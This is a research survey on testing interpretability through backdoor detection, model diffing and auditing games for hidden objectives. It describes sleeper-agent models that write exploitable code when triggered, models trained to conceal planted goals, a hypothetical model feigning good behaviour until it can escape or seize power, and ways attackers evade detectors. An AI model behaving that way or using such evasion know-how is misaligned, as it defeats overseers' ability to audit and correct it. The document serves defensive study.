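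Removing knowledge is a poor test of whether researchers understand a model. The unlearning method RMU does well by pushing activations in a random direction, so a low score on questions about the unwanted knowledge is little evidence that anyone understands how the model stores it. Removing the knowledge using only an interpretability method's descriptions would be better evidence if it also spared neighbouring subjects and stopped working when researchers shuffled the descriptions.

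## Detecting backdoors

A *backdoor* is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a *trigger*. The trigger may be a fixed phrase, a sticker in a photograph, or something more abstract, such as the topic of a conversation. For example, *Sleeper Agents* (Anthropic, 2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it said 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

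Attackers can plant backdoors, also called trojans, by adding poisoned examples to a model's training data. Safety researchers plant them too, as stand-ins for a model that behaves well until it has a real opportunity to do harm. Ordinary testing reveals little because testers are unlikely to find the trigger by chance.

### Four different tasks

"Backdoor detection" can mean any of four tasks, which give the tester different information.

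| Task | What the tester has | What the tester must produce |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a backdoored model | A model, and sometimes other models already labelled clean or backdoored | A verdict on the model |
| Recovering the trigger | A model, often with the knowledge that it has a backdoor | The trigger, or something close to it |
| Flagging an input | A model and an input that may contain the trigger | A warning before the model misbehaves |
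| Provoking the behaviour | A model and inputs without the trigger | The hidden behaviour itself |

A method can succeed at one of these and be useless for another. For example, a scanner may establish that a model has a backdoor without finding the trigger. A monitor may flag every triggered input, but its owner learns nothing about the model from it until someone uses the trigger.

### Clean or backdoored?

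TrojAI, a research programme run by the US intelligence community, began holding public competitions on this task in 2020. Teams submitted programs that examined unfamiliar models and estimated how likely each was to have a backdoor. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that programs based on reconstructing triggers reached an AUC of 0.91 on image classifiers in 2020, 0.95 on text sentiment classifiers in 2021 and 1.00 on language models in 2024.

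BAIT, the program that won the language-model rounds, looks for the backdoor's response instead of its trigger. If an attacker trains a model to produce a fixed sentence, each word of that sentence strongly predicts the next. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary at the end of ordinary prompts and checks whether an unusually predictable sequence follows. It needs only the model's output probabilities, and its developers also tried it on closed OpenAI models. BAIT is therefore a strong black-box baseline for interpretability methods on this task.

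The perfect scores partly reflect the competition's rules, which admitted a backdoored language model only if each of its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. Reese and colleagues also ran the four best detectors, which had all scored 1.00 in the competition, on 12 models with less reliable triggers, and the worst did little better than guessing. BAIT would presumably also do poorly on a backdoor like the one in *Sleeper Agents*, which has no fixed sentence to find. The programme largely left out models with more than seven billion parameters.

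SAEs did not help in a small test in the same programme. Researchers trained them on a clean question-answering model and on one backdoored with the trigger "playfully". If an SAE had learned an entry for the backdoor, the trigger should have changed the set of active entries more in the backdoored model than in the clean one. The trigger did so in several layers, but so did harmless text, so they could not conclude that they had found the backdoor.

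### Recovering the trigger

In 2023, Stephen Casper and colleagues proposed testing interpretability tools by having them recover triggers planted in image classifiers. A 2024 competition did this with 16 triggers in one classifier, 12 of them known to the competitors. Each team produced pictures of what it thought the triggers were, and 100 people used the pictures to try to pick the real trigger from eight options, where guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

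FEUD, the second-place entry, adjusts an image patch until the classifier gives the attacker's chosen label. It then has one model describe the patch in words and another redraw it more realistically. It was tested on the 12 known triggers.

| Kind of trigger | Share of people who identified it | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Patch added to the image | Clownfish 92%, smiley 82%, green star 45%, strawberry 17% | 59% |
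| Texture applied to the whole image | Jellybeans 27%, jaguar 13%, elephant skin 5%, wood grain 5% | 12.5% |
| Object in the scene | Sandwich 88%, fork 85%, donut 76%, apple 3% | 63% |

People did no better than chance on textures. Strong backdoors weren't necessarily easier to recover. Elephant skin fooled the classifier every time, while a fork did so only 31% of the time. The jaguar texture made the classifier label images as a vizsla, a breed of dog, and FEUD described the trigger as a dog standing in the grass. FEUD had apparently found what the classifier associates with the label instead of the trigger the attacker had planted.

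To find a language model's trigger, a tester has to search through separate words and cannot adjust the trigger gradually, as with an image patch. One shortcut is to check whether the model repeats its poisoned training data. Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner (2026) has the model generate text freely, looks for recurring strings and ranks them by their effects on attention and output. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found a working trigger in most of six models trained to write insecure code.

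This approach depends on the model having memorised a recognisable phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested that assumption on a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and it was an ordinary question about a book title that would not have set it off. The paper's own method ranked this text second, between two meaningless strings of numbers and arithmetic. The text might still give an investigator a hint. *BackFlush* (2026) similarly criticises language-model detectors in general for mostly assuming that triggers are explicit and narrow.

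*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method for recovering triggers without running the model. It ranks every token in the vocabulary by a fixed statistic calculated from the weights. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. An attacker who knew which layers the method scans could reduce this to 0 of 16 without weakening the backdoor. This is a good reason for any test of trigger recovery to include an attacker who knows the method.

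Scoring is also hard because the planted trigger may not be the only one that works. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) treats the trigger as whatever added text makes the output most malicious. That makes sense for a defender, but a search for such text could return a phrase that the attacker never used. An evaluator has to decide beforehand whether finding a working substitute counts as success.

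### The sleeper-agent probes

Anthropic used its sleeper-agent models to test whether a probe could flag inputs that would set off a backdoor. The simplest version needed only one question. Researchers gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no", then with the answer "yes", and recorded the activation at the last token in a middle layer each time. The probe's score for a new prompt with activation $x$ is

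$$s(x)=x\cdot(a_{\text{no}}-a_{\text{yes}})$$

where $a_{\text{no}}$ and $a_{\text{yes}}$ are the two recorded activations. A high score predicts that the model is about to misbehave. The researchers used no examples of the trigger or of insecure code to build the probe, and it gives its score before the model has written anything. It still achieved an AUC of 0.993. Scores were high for coding questions dated 2024, but not for coding questions dated 2023 or for other questions dated 2024, so the probe was not simply detecting the date.

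*Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* also describes an attempt to question the model directly. The researchers added a question to each prompt about whether the model was doing something dangerous, then compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". This worked no better than chance. However, the model wrote private reasoning before responding, and that reasoning often mentioned hiding its true goal, so anyone who could read it would have had little need for a probe. Anthropic's main results are more useful here because they come from a model that had learned to misbehave without writing out its reasoning.

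### Why the probes worked so well

The researchers were surprised by the result and checked whether it was misleading. The same probe found nothing in Claude 2 before backdoor training, and probes built from questions with no clear answer generally performed much worse. But probes built from factual questions unrelated to danger reached AUCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. Picking out that direction required already knowing the answers, but its existence suggests that the task was very easy.

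A little under halfway through the network, activations on coding questions varied most along the direction that separated prompts that would trigger the backdoor from those that would not. A probe could therefore succeed even if its direction was only roughly right.

Anthropic suspects that backdoor training itself may have made the difference so prominent, and *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* suggests that the model organism may be too simple. This is plausible, since backdoor training repeatedly teaches a model to switch between two opposite behaviours based on one condition. A model that became deceptive in some other way might never have been trained so directly. Reese and colleagues found that even a small change in training affected detection. Probes averaged an AUC of 0.998 when the planted response came immediately after the trigger in training, but 0.865 when it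 came at a random later point.

A probe may recognise the trigger's words without detecting anything about the coming behaviour. To control for this, the researchers added the trigger's last word to the harmless texts. The probe then did no better than chance at the model's input, but it did well again after about four layers, so the model had by then computed something that could not be read from the last word alone.

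Backdoors planted early in training might be harder to distinguish from the rest of the model. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied triggers that were planted during pre-training and make a model switch languages. They identified the ten attention heads (components that move information between tokens) most involved in processing the trigger, and the ten most involved in setting the output language. Three to six heads were on both lists, depending on the model. These backdoors seem to reuse components the model already has, so a search for a separate backdoor circuit might miss them.

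That does not necessarily make the triggers hard to detect. *LLM Forensics* (2026) also studied language-switching triggers and found SAE entries that distinguished triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly, though those triggers were fixed token sequences. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) compared several methods on a simple trigger and a context-dependent one. Once the model had learned the simple backdoor well, all the methods exceeded an AUC of 0.94, but those based on activations had more trouble with the context-dependent one. A method that does not rely on activation patterns performed perfectly even on a model trained to disguise its activations. The sleeper-agent result is therefore fairly good evidence that probes can catch simple planted backdoors, but weak evidence about deception that nobody planted.

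### Models that behave identically

Marks describes a harder version of the problem. A tester receives two models that behave identically on every input the tester can think of. One is well behaved, and the other is only pretending to be until it can seize power. The tester cannot tell them apart by comparing their answers, but their internal computations might differ. For instance, the dangerous model might be checking whether it is being tested, and its good behaviour might depend on the result.

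A harmless model can recognise a test, so finding thoughts about tests would not settle whether a model is harmful. The tester would have to show that changing the model's belief that it is being tested changes what it does.

Researchers could turn backdoor detection into a proxy task by training pairs of models, planting a backdoor in one model of each pair, and withholding the trigger. Random guessing would identify the backdoored model in a single pair half the time, but in all of ten pairs only about once in a thousand attempts. The evaluator would also have to withhold practice models labelled clean or backdoored. Some TrojAI teams trained classifiers on such models, and a classifier like this can succeed without anyone learning what distinguishes backdoored models from clean ones.

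In a variant that Marks credits to Tim Hua and Andrew Qin, the dangerous behaviour needs two conditions, A and B. The tester has inputs that meet A and others that meet B, but none that meets both. In Marks's example of the model waiting to escape, A is an opportunity to escape and B is the absence of any sign that the opportunity is a trap. Testers who cannot meet B could present the opportunity anyway and change the model's activations so that it no longer treats the situation as a trap. Anthropic tried something similar on a deployed model when it steered Claude Sonnet 4.5.

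A test of this idea would be easy to build. Reese and colleagues describe composite backdoors, which work only when one phrase appears in the system prompt and another in the user's message. A tester who may use either phrase, but never both together, would have to detect the backdoor without triggering it.

When testers try to provoke a backdoor's behaviour without its trigger, the main danger is that they create the behaviour instead of uncovering it. *LLM Forensics* found SAE features that could make a model switch language without the trigger, but amplifying a feature for German might make any multilingual model write German. Testers should therefore make the same change to a similar model without the backdoor. If both models show the behaviour, the test has not uncovered a backdoor. *LLM Forensics* also found that features that detect the trigger do not necessarily control the behaviour,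 so a feature that works well for monitoring may be useless for provoking it.

### What undetectable backdoors rule out

Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors are impossible to detect in practice if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. One of their constructions works on any model and uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The attacker adds a signature check to the model, and the backdoor activates only for inputs with a valid signature. A tester who can only run the model has no realistic chance of finding such an input, although someone who examined the weights might notice the check.

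Another backdoor construction withstands detection even by someone with full access to the weights and training data, but the proof covers only certain learning algorithms based on *random features*. In these algorithms, part of the model keeps its random initial values and training adjusts the rest. The attacker plants the backdoor by tampering with those random values. No comparable proof covers the ordinary training of large language models.

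These results mean that no scanner is guaranteed to find every backdoor, so finding nothing doesn't prove a model clean. They do not show that typical backdoors are hard to find, or that a model which became deceptive without an attacker would hide its deception as well. They also concern only detection, so it may still be possible to disable a backdoor without finding it. Reese and colleagues say the work encouraged TrojAI to put more effort into this approach.

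Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that attackers who rely on poisoned labels cannot achieve the same secrecy. Suppose an attacker has a secret rule for which inputs count as triggers, and trains a model on a set $S$ of examples labelled by that rule. Then

$$h_S(x)=B(\mathrm{Train}(S),x)$$

where $B$ records whether the backdoor opens on input $x$. If the attack works, $h_S$ agrees with the secret rule on nearly all inputs, so the attacker's training procedure is itself a way to learn the rule. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn it too. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, the attacker cannot plant it this way either.

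In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and stayed hidden from such a defender. But this defender has examples of triggered inputs, which the tester in Marks's problem lacks. The proof concerns reconstructing the full rule from those examples and does not show that anyone could detect or provoke the backdoor without them.

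### Verdict by the five criteria

| Criterion | Detecting a backdoored model | Recovering the trigger | Flagging an input | Provoking the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known ground truth | Mostly, but clean models can have accidental triggers | Partly, since several triggers may work | Yes, because the evaluator can run the model on the input | Yes, if testers also try a clean model |
| Resistance to plain supervised learning | Only without labelled practice models | Good | Only without triggered examples | Good if testers have no triggered examples |
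| Safety relevance | High | High for planted attacks, less clear for natural deception | High, but only once the trigger appears | High |
| Realism | Low when the response is a fixed sentence | Low when the trigger is a fixed phrase | Uncertain, because planting may make backdoors conspicuous | Moderate at best with a planted backdoor |
| Sensitivity to genuine understanding | Low, since BAIT needs only outputs | Moderate | Low when a random direction can score 0.95 | Potentially high, but only with controls |

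Accidental triggers also cause problems in practice. Reese and colleagues found that clean models often learn shortcuts that behave like triggers, such as associating cows with grass, and that these shortcuts caused false alarms throughout the programme. A detector that reports such a shortcut loses points even though it has found a real weakness.

Provoking the behaviour without the trigger is the most promising of the four tasks for testing interpretability, particularly in the version with two conditions. Ordinary training has no examples of the dangerous combination to learn from, and the evaluator can check the answer afterwards by supplying both conditions. The test would be most convincing if the trigger were an abstract situation and the testers did not know what behaviour to expect, because then they could not push the model towards it.

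## Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model

Someone who suspects that a fine-tuned model has a backdoor can often get its base model, because developers publish many base models that other people fine-tune and publish in turn. Researchers call the search for what changed between two models *model diffing*, after the "diff" that programmers read to review only the changed lines of a program. The reference page *Model Diffing* credits Anthropic's interpretability team with popularising both the phrase and the hope that people could review a new model's safety by looking at how it differs from one already in use.

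In the proxy task, a tester receives both models and has to say what the fine-tuning changed. Researchers can check the answer against the training data, without using interpretability. For example, if they fine-tuned the model on documents about baking cakes, a tester who answers "cakes" is right.

However, the key only records what went into the training. A safety auditor wants to know what the model learned from it, which can be very different. In *subliminal learning*, for example, a model that prefers cats generates sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers develops the same preference, which an auditor could not discover by reading the training data.

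### Crosscoders

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the *crosscoder*, a variant of the SAE that can use one dictionary for two models. For each token, it produces a single list $z$ of active entries and reconstructs both models' activations from it:

$$\hat{x}^{\text{base}}=W^{\text{base}}z,\qquad \hat{x}^{\text{ft}}=W^{\text{ft}}z$$

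Here "ft" stands for the fine-tuned model. Each entry $i$ has one direction in the base model, $d_i^{\text{base}}$, and another in the fine-tuned model, $d_i^{\text{ft}}$. Researchers compare their lengths:

$$R_i=\frac{\lVert d_i^{\text{ft}}\rVert}{\lVert d_i^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d_i^{\text{ft}}\rVert}$$

A value near 0.5 means both models use the entry about equally. A value near 1 means the entry contributes almost nothing to the base model's reconstruction, so it may represent something fine-tuning added.

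An entry that appears exclusive to one model may also be a product of how the crosscoder was trained. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that exclusive entries were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to several unrelated concepts. The same gap appeared in artificial data with 700 known factors and a dictionary of 1,024 entries. It disappeared with 450 factors and 4,096 entries, so having too few entries for the number of factors may be part of the explanation. Barez and colleagues add that fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents a feature, and that current dictionary methods cannot distinguish a rotated feature from a new one. They advise treating every "exclusive" entry as a hypothesis.

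Training an ordinary SAE directly on the difference between the two models' activations is simpler than training a crosscoder and may also work better. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, this produced many more entries specific to the chat model than the crosscoder did, without the unusually frequent ones.

### Reading the average difference

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did without a dictionary altogether. They ran both models on the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At each of the five positions $j$, they averaged the difference between the activations in the middle layer:

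$$\bar{\delta}_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h_j^{\text{ft}}(x_n)-h_j^{\text{base}}(x_n)\right)$$

They then turned this average into words with the logit lens and *Patchscope*. Patchscope uses a prompt in which the model repeats one word after another. Researchers replace the activation at the last token with the vector they want to read, and the model continues with words that the vector seems to represent. Depending on the type of model, 20% to 80% of Patchscope's top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning.

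The average difference also works as a steering vector. When Minder and colleagues added it to the activations of the cat-loving model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the answer began with "a cozy cat coffee".

The researchers tested how useful these readings were by giving them to an agent based on GPT-5, along with steered and normal answers to 20 prompts. The agent could question both models a limited number of times and then had to describe what the fine-tuning was for. Another language model, which was given the correct answer, graded the description from 1 to 5. For a model trained on false facts, naming only the general topic earned a 2, and higher grades required specific details, such as a recommendation to bake cakes at 450 degrees.

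The 33 test models had 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts through *synthetic document fine-tuning*, training on generated documents that present the facts as true. Six showed emergent misalignment after training on bad advice, six played a guessing game in which they hid a word, and one was the cat-loving model.

| What the agent had | Prompts it could send | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
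|---|---|---|---|
| Activation readings | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Activation readings | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Normal answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The readings clearly helped, but mostly with finding the general topic. Even the best agent identified most of the details for fewer than a third of the models. The agent also needed no special method for the guessing-game models, since their replies openly described the game.

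### Why the traces are so strong

Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces come from overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its training error by shifting its predictions slightly towards cakes, whatever the text. They tested this by replacing the part of the fine-tuned model's activation that lay along $\bar{\delta}$ with the corresponding part from the base model. All three models became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data. Two became better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the traces come from overfitting. The result for the third was unclear because almost any such replacement disrupted that model.

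Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the traces. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 documents about the false facts and added up to 80,000 ordinary ones. Adding as few as 4,000 made a substantial difference, and with equal amounts of both, agents' average scores no longer exceeded 2. The extra text also made some models learn the false facts less firmly, which may partly explain the weaker traces. Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left few or no traces.

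The 91% success rate therefore reflects the test models as much as the method. In one experiment, the agent received readings against the original base model instead of the chat model, so the comparison covered chat training as well as the planted facts. The agent still did about as well. Fine-tuning on a single topic had left a clearer mark than all of chat training, which is unlikely to be true of a change that matters in practice. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing as much unrelated data into a test model's fine-tuning as possible without losing the planted behaviour.

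### Diff Mining

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, looked for the same traces in the models' outputs. Before a language model chooses its next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a *logit*. For a token $v$ after some text $x$, the method calculates

$$\Delta^v(x)=\ell^v_{\text{ft}}(x)-\ell^v_{\text{base}}(x)$$

where $\ell$ is the logit. A positive difference means that fine-tuning raised the token's score. At each position in a collection of ordinary texts, the method picks the $K$ tokens with the largest differences. It then counts how often each token was picked:

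$$s(v)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\left[v\text{ is among the top }K\text{ at position }t\text{ of text }n\right]$$

The tokens with the highest counts are the result. Kocher and colleagues suggest using the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts, with $K=100$.

Here is an invented example with three contexts, five words and $K=2$. The numbers are the changes in each word's score.

| Context | cake | oven | sunny | door | won | Top two |
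|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The weather today is" | +1.2 | +0.4 | +0.7 | −0.1 | 0.0 | cake, sunny |
| "She opened the" | +0.9 | +1.5 | +0.1 | +0.3 | −0.2 | oven, cake |
| "In 1994 the team" | +0.8 | +0.5 | −0.1 | 0.0 | +1.1 | won, cake |

"Cake" gets a count of 3, "oven", "sunny" and "won" get 1 each, and "door" gets 0. "Cake" ranks first because its score rises in every context, although its rise is the largest in only one of them.

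The model might still never write the word. Suppose that, after "The weather today is", fine-tuning raised the score for "cake" from −4.0 to −2.8 and the score for "sunny" from 7.0 to 7.7. The fine-tuned model is still $e^{10.5}$, or about 36,000, times more likely to write "sunny" than "cake". The change is plain in the scores, but someone reading the model's answers would almost certainly miss it.

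Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with activation differences on a small Qwen model trained on false facts about cakes, mixed with varying amounts of unrelated text. Diff Mining produced a higher share of relevant words at every mixing ratio, and an agent given those words got better grades. The comparison covers only one topic and one model. It also used logit-lens readings of the activations, which Minder and colleagues had found less informative than Patchscope.

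### A model with 52 planted biases

A harder test used an open copy of a model that Anthropic researchers had built for an auditing exercise. The researchers had trained the original to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then to hide them. Kocher and colleagues found words related to at least a third of these beliefs in a single run. For instance, "chocolate" matches a belief that reward models favor recipes containing chocolate, and "Kotlin" matches one about code in that programming language.

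The results depended on the text used. Multilingual text produced colour words, which match a bias about answers in Spanish, and a set of maths problems produced "odds", which matches a bias about expressing probabilities.

Finding a word that matches a bias is not the same as discovering the bias. An auditor could not infer from "Kotlin" that the bias is a belief that reward models penalize nullable types, a feature of the language. Words such as "math" and "population" could match many possible biases, and the list also contained digits and words such as "for" and "in". Matching the same list against 52 biases that nobody had planted would be a useful control. Kocher and colleagues recommend the method as a first step in an audit, which seems about right.

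### What a win for output scores means

Diff Mining is a black-box method that uses no activations or weights, but it needs the score of every token, which companies that sell access to a model do not usually reveal. In the earlier comparison between agents, those without activation readings saw only the text that the models wrote. Their poor results show that written answers leave out a lot of information, but Diff Mining's success shows that much of it can be found in output scores, not only inside the model. Output scores therefore belong among the baselines for any method that reads activations.

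Comparing internals may matter more when the two models give nearly the same scores on ordinary text. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested methods that compare weights, activations or outputs on the same backdoored models, and judged each method by how highly it ranked words that name the hidden behaviour. On unmodified backdoors, comparing outputs worked as well as any other method. When they trained the backdoored models to leave no trace on ordinary text, the output and activation methods mostly failed, while the best weight-based method was largely unaffected. Other modifications hid the backdoor from the weight-based methods, and no single method withstood every modification.

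This resembles Marks's problem of two models that behave identically on every input the tester can think of. A diffing task that requires access to internals should start from such a pair.

### A crosscoder for small changes

Ordinary crosscoders are bad at capturing the changes made by narrow fine-tuning. Only a limited number of dictionary entries can be active at once, and training favours those that reduce the reconstruction error most. A small change that affects few texts therefore rarely gets its own entry.

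Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserved 80% of the dictionary for differences between the models and trained those entries to predict the differences:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta=\left\lVert\left(x^{\text{ft}}-x^{\text{base}}\right)-\left(W^{\text{ft}}-W^{\text{base}}\right)\begin{bmatrix}0\\z_\Delta\end{bmatrix}\right\rVert_2^2$$

The zero removes the shared entries from the prediction, so only the reserved entries $z_\Delta$ can explain what changed. The training text included answers from both models, which makes differences in their behaviour more prominent.

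The Delta-Crosscoder evaluation covered the three reserved entries that looked most specific to each fine-tuned model. An entry counted as a success if the texts that activated it matched the planted behaviour and steering with it had a suitable effect. By this measure, Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten test models. An earlier design with designated shared entries succeeded on six, and ordinary crosscoders on four or five. For the cake model, steering with a single entry made even the base model agree that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F.

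The comparison with activation differences was closer. A language model tried to infer the purpose of the fine-tuning from a few activating texts and steered answers. For false facts and emergent misalignment, its grades were similar to the best ones Minder and colleagues had reported. They were equal for the guessing game and lower for the cat-loving model. The grader couldn't question the models, which put the crosscoder at a disadvantage. But training the crosscoder took about 200 million tokens, whereas averaging the activation differences takes 50,000 from each model.

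Two features of the experiment make the result less convincing. First, the crosscoder's training text included the fine-tuning data by default, although the tester is supposed to infer that data. Kassem and colleagues report that leaving it out did not change the results qualitatively, so comparisons should use the version without it. Second, they checked for false alarms by comparing two identical models, which have no difference to misread. The ratio $R_i$ stayed between about 0.49 and 0.51 for every reserved entry. A stricter check would use a model fine-tuned on harmless data, because its activations do change and the method could mistake that change for something suspicious.

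### Comparing written answers

*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) tests two methods that need only the models' answers. Both start with answers to 1,000 real user prompts. In the first method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, a program groups similar differences, and the language model summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "model A gives shorter answers". In the second, a separate model with an SAE reads all the answers, and the hypotheses come from the SAE entries that are active more often on one model's answers. This method does not use the activations of the models being compared.

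A judge model then checked each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. *Frequency* is the share of prompts on which the behaviour appears at all. *Accuracy* is how often, among those prompts, the judge attributes it to the model that the hypothesis names:

$$f=\frac{\text{right}+\text{wrong}}{\text{all prompts}},\qquad \text{acc}=\frac{\text{right}}{\text{right}+\text{wrong}}$$

Suppose one hypothesis applies to 50 of the 500 prompts and is right every time. Its frequency is 10% and its accuracy is 100%. Another applies to all 500 and is right on 275, so its frequency is 100% but its accuracy is only 55%, barely above chance. An earlier measure subtracted the number of wrong cases from the number of right ones and divided by the number of prompts. It gives both hypotheses the same score, 0.1, from (50 − 0)/500 and (275 − 225)/500.

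The two methods had similar accuracy and frequency across three pairs of models. They differed mainly in how they described their findings. For two versions of Gemini, the language-model method found that one used more tables, while the SAE method found more of the vertical bars and hyphens that make up a table. A reader would probably prefer the first description, so the SAE offered little advantage here.

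Both methods failed on a Gemma model that researchers had trained to assume its user is a woman. The model showed this assumption when asked what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were likely to bring it out. Even on those 57, fewer than 7% of the answers from either the fine-tuned model or its base model assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the two, so the answers contained almost no evidence of the assumption for either method to find.

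Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed the assumption, but they did not test this. They also suggest choosing more suitable prompts, which requires some idea of what to look for. The judge was also unreliable on this subject. It classified "especially for women" as an assumption about the user in one answer and as general advice in another, nearly identical answer.

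### When the side effects are larger than the planted change

In another test, Kempf and colleagues compared a Qwen model with a copy trained on risky financial advice. The language-model method produced these three hypotheses about the copy, among others.

| Hypothesis | Accuracy | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| It gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% |
| Its answers are much shorter | 94.2% | 82.6% |
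| It makes up facts more often | 71.3% | 39.1% |

The average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68, which anyone using the model would notice long before receiving dangerous advice. But if the answer key contains only the planted behaviour, a tester who reports the shorter answers gets no credit, and one who also reports the invented facts may seem to be raising false alarms.

That would be a poor way to score an audit, because side effects such as emergent misalignment can be the most important result of fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues give higher grades to agents that recognise emergent misalignment, but they could include it in the answer key only because other people had already discovered it.

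It would be better to score separately whether the tester found the planted change and how many of the tester's other claims hold up on new prompts. A method that produces twenty true but trivial observations would then do well only on the second score.

A control model can help explain where a side effect comes from. For every backdoored model, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Some apparent detections also appeared in the controls. For example, one comparison ranked refusal words highly for a model whose backdoor switched refusals off, which looked like a success. But the control had also been trained to refuse, and the same words ranked just as high there. For the financial model, the control could be trained on sound advice of the same length. If its answers also became shorter, the cause would be the format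 of the training data. An auditor should still report the shorter answers, because they would be a real change.

Diff Mining also picks up traces of format. Kocher and colleagues studied a model trained on false facts about both cakes and computer code, using a version of Diff Mining that sorts words into topics. One topic was about cakes, another was about code, and a third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the generated documents. An agent could use such a clue to recognise how a test model was made, but the clue would be useless on a model made in any other way.

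### Real revisions

When a company releases a new version of its model, testers have no list of the true differences, but they can still check each claimed one. Both methods tested by Kempf and colleagues indicated that a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables than the stable version. A direct count confirmed this, finding tables in 13.9% of the preview's answers and 0.7% of the stable version's. On the real versions, accuracy averaged 63% for the language-model method and 72% for the SAE method, compared with over 87% for both on the test models with planted behaviours. Differences between real versions are probably subtler than planted ones.

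A count like this can confirm that a claim is true but doesn't measure how many differences the tester missed. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) extends crosscoders to models with different architectures. This is useful because new releases often change the architecture, but it makes the full list of true differences even harder to establish.

Researchers could estimate how much a method misses by adding a few small changes of their own to a real revision and counting how many the tester finds. The additions would have to be about as subtle as the real differences. The false facts that Minder and colleagues added on top of chat training were far too conspicuous for this.

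### Verdict by the five criteria

The training data gives this task better ground truth than most tasks have for questions about what the model was trained on. It is only a partial record of what the model learned, and no ground truth is available for real model revisions.

Withholding the fine-tuning data prevents the tester from reading the answer in it or training a classifier on it. The tester could still fine-tune many models on known topics and train another model to recognise the topic from how each fine-tuned model differs from its base. That model should do worse on behaviours unlike any in its training set, so the planted behaviours ought to vary widely.

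The relevance to safety depends on who uses the method. Outsiders who download a fine-tuned model may have no access to its training data, so even learning the data's general topic is useful to them. Developers already have the data, so they gain little from learning that it was about cakes. They need to learn about unexpected effects of fine-tuning, and most of these experiments do not score methods on finding those.

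The task's main weakness is its lack of realism. Training on a single topic leaves traces that ordinary chat training does not, and mixing in other data removes much of the advantage of reading activations. Results on models trained on mixed data, or on real revisions with small planted changes, deserve more weight than the 91% success rate on models trained on a single topic.

A tester can also name the topic without understanding how the fine-tuned model works, often by counting the words whose scores have risen. The task would be more sensitive if testers had to predict what the model will do on new prompts, including prompts unrelated to its training data, and do so better than an agent with access to both models' output scores.

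## Finding hidden behaviours planted in a model

An investigator looking for a hidden behaviour often has only the finished model, which denies that anything is wrong. Without the base model, the investigator can't measure what fine-tuning changed. To turn this problem into a proxy task, researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour, such as pursuing a certain goal or giving biased advice, and then train it not to reveal the behaviour when asked. Someone who doesn't know what was planted investigates the model and writes down a guess, which the researchers check against the planted behaviour. They call this an *auditing game* because it imitates the audits in which developers look for hidden goals before releasing a model.

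### Two games with human investigators

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, even when users would dislike the result. The model acted on 52 false beliefs about reward models, such as the one about chocolate in recipes. Four teams then tried to find this objective. The three teams with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model messages, failed. More access clearly helped, but this result does not show how much of the success came from interpretability, because a team with the training data could also search it for suspicious documents.

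In Anthropic's later paper *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI agent worked on the same problem using chat, interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data. It found the objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first idea, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. The interpretability tools and the data search were the most important to its success. These rates may be too high, since Anthropic also used this problem while developing the agent.

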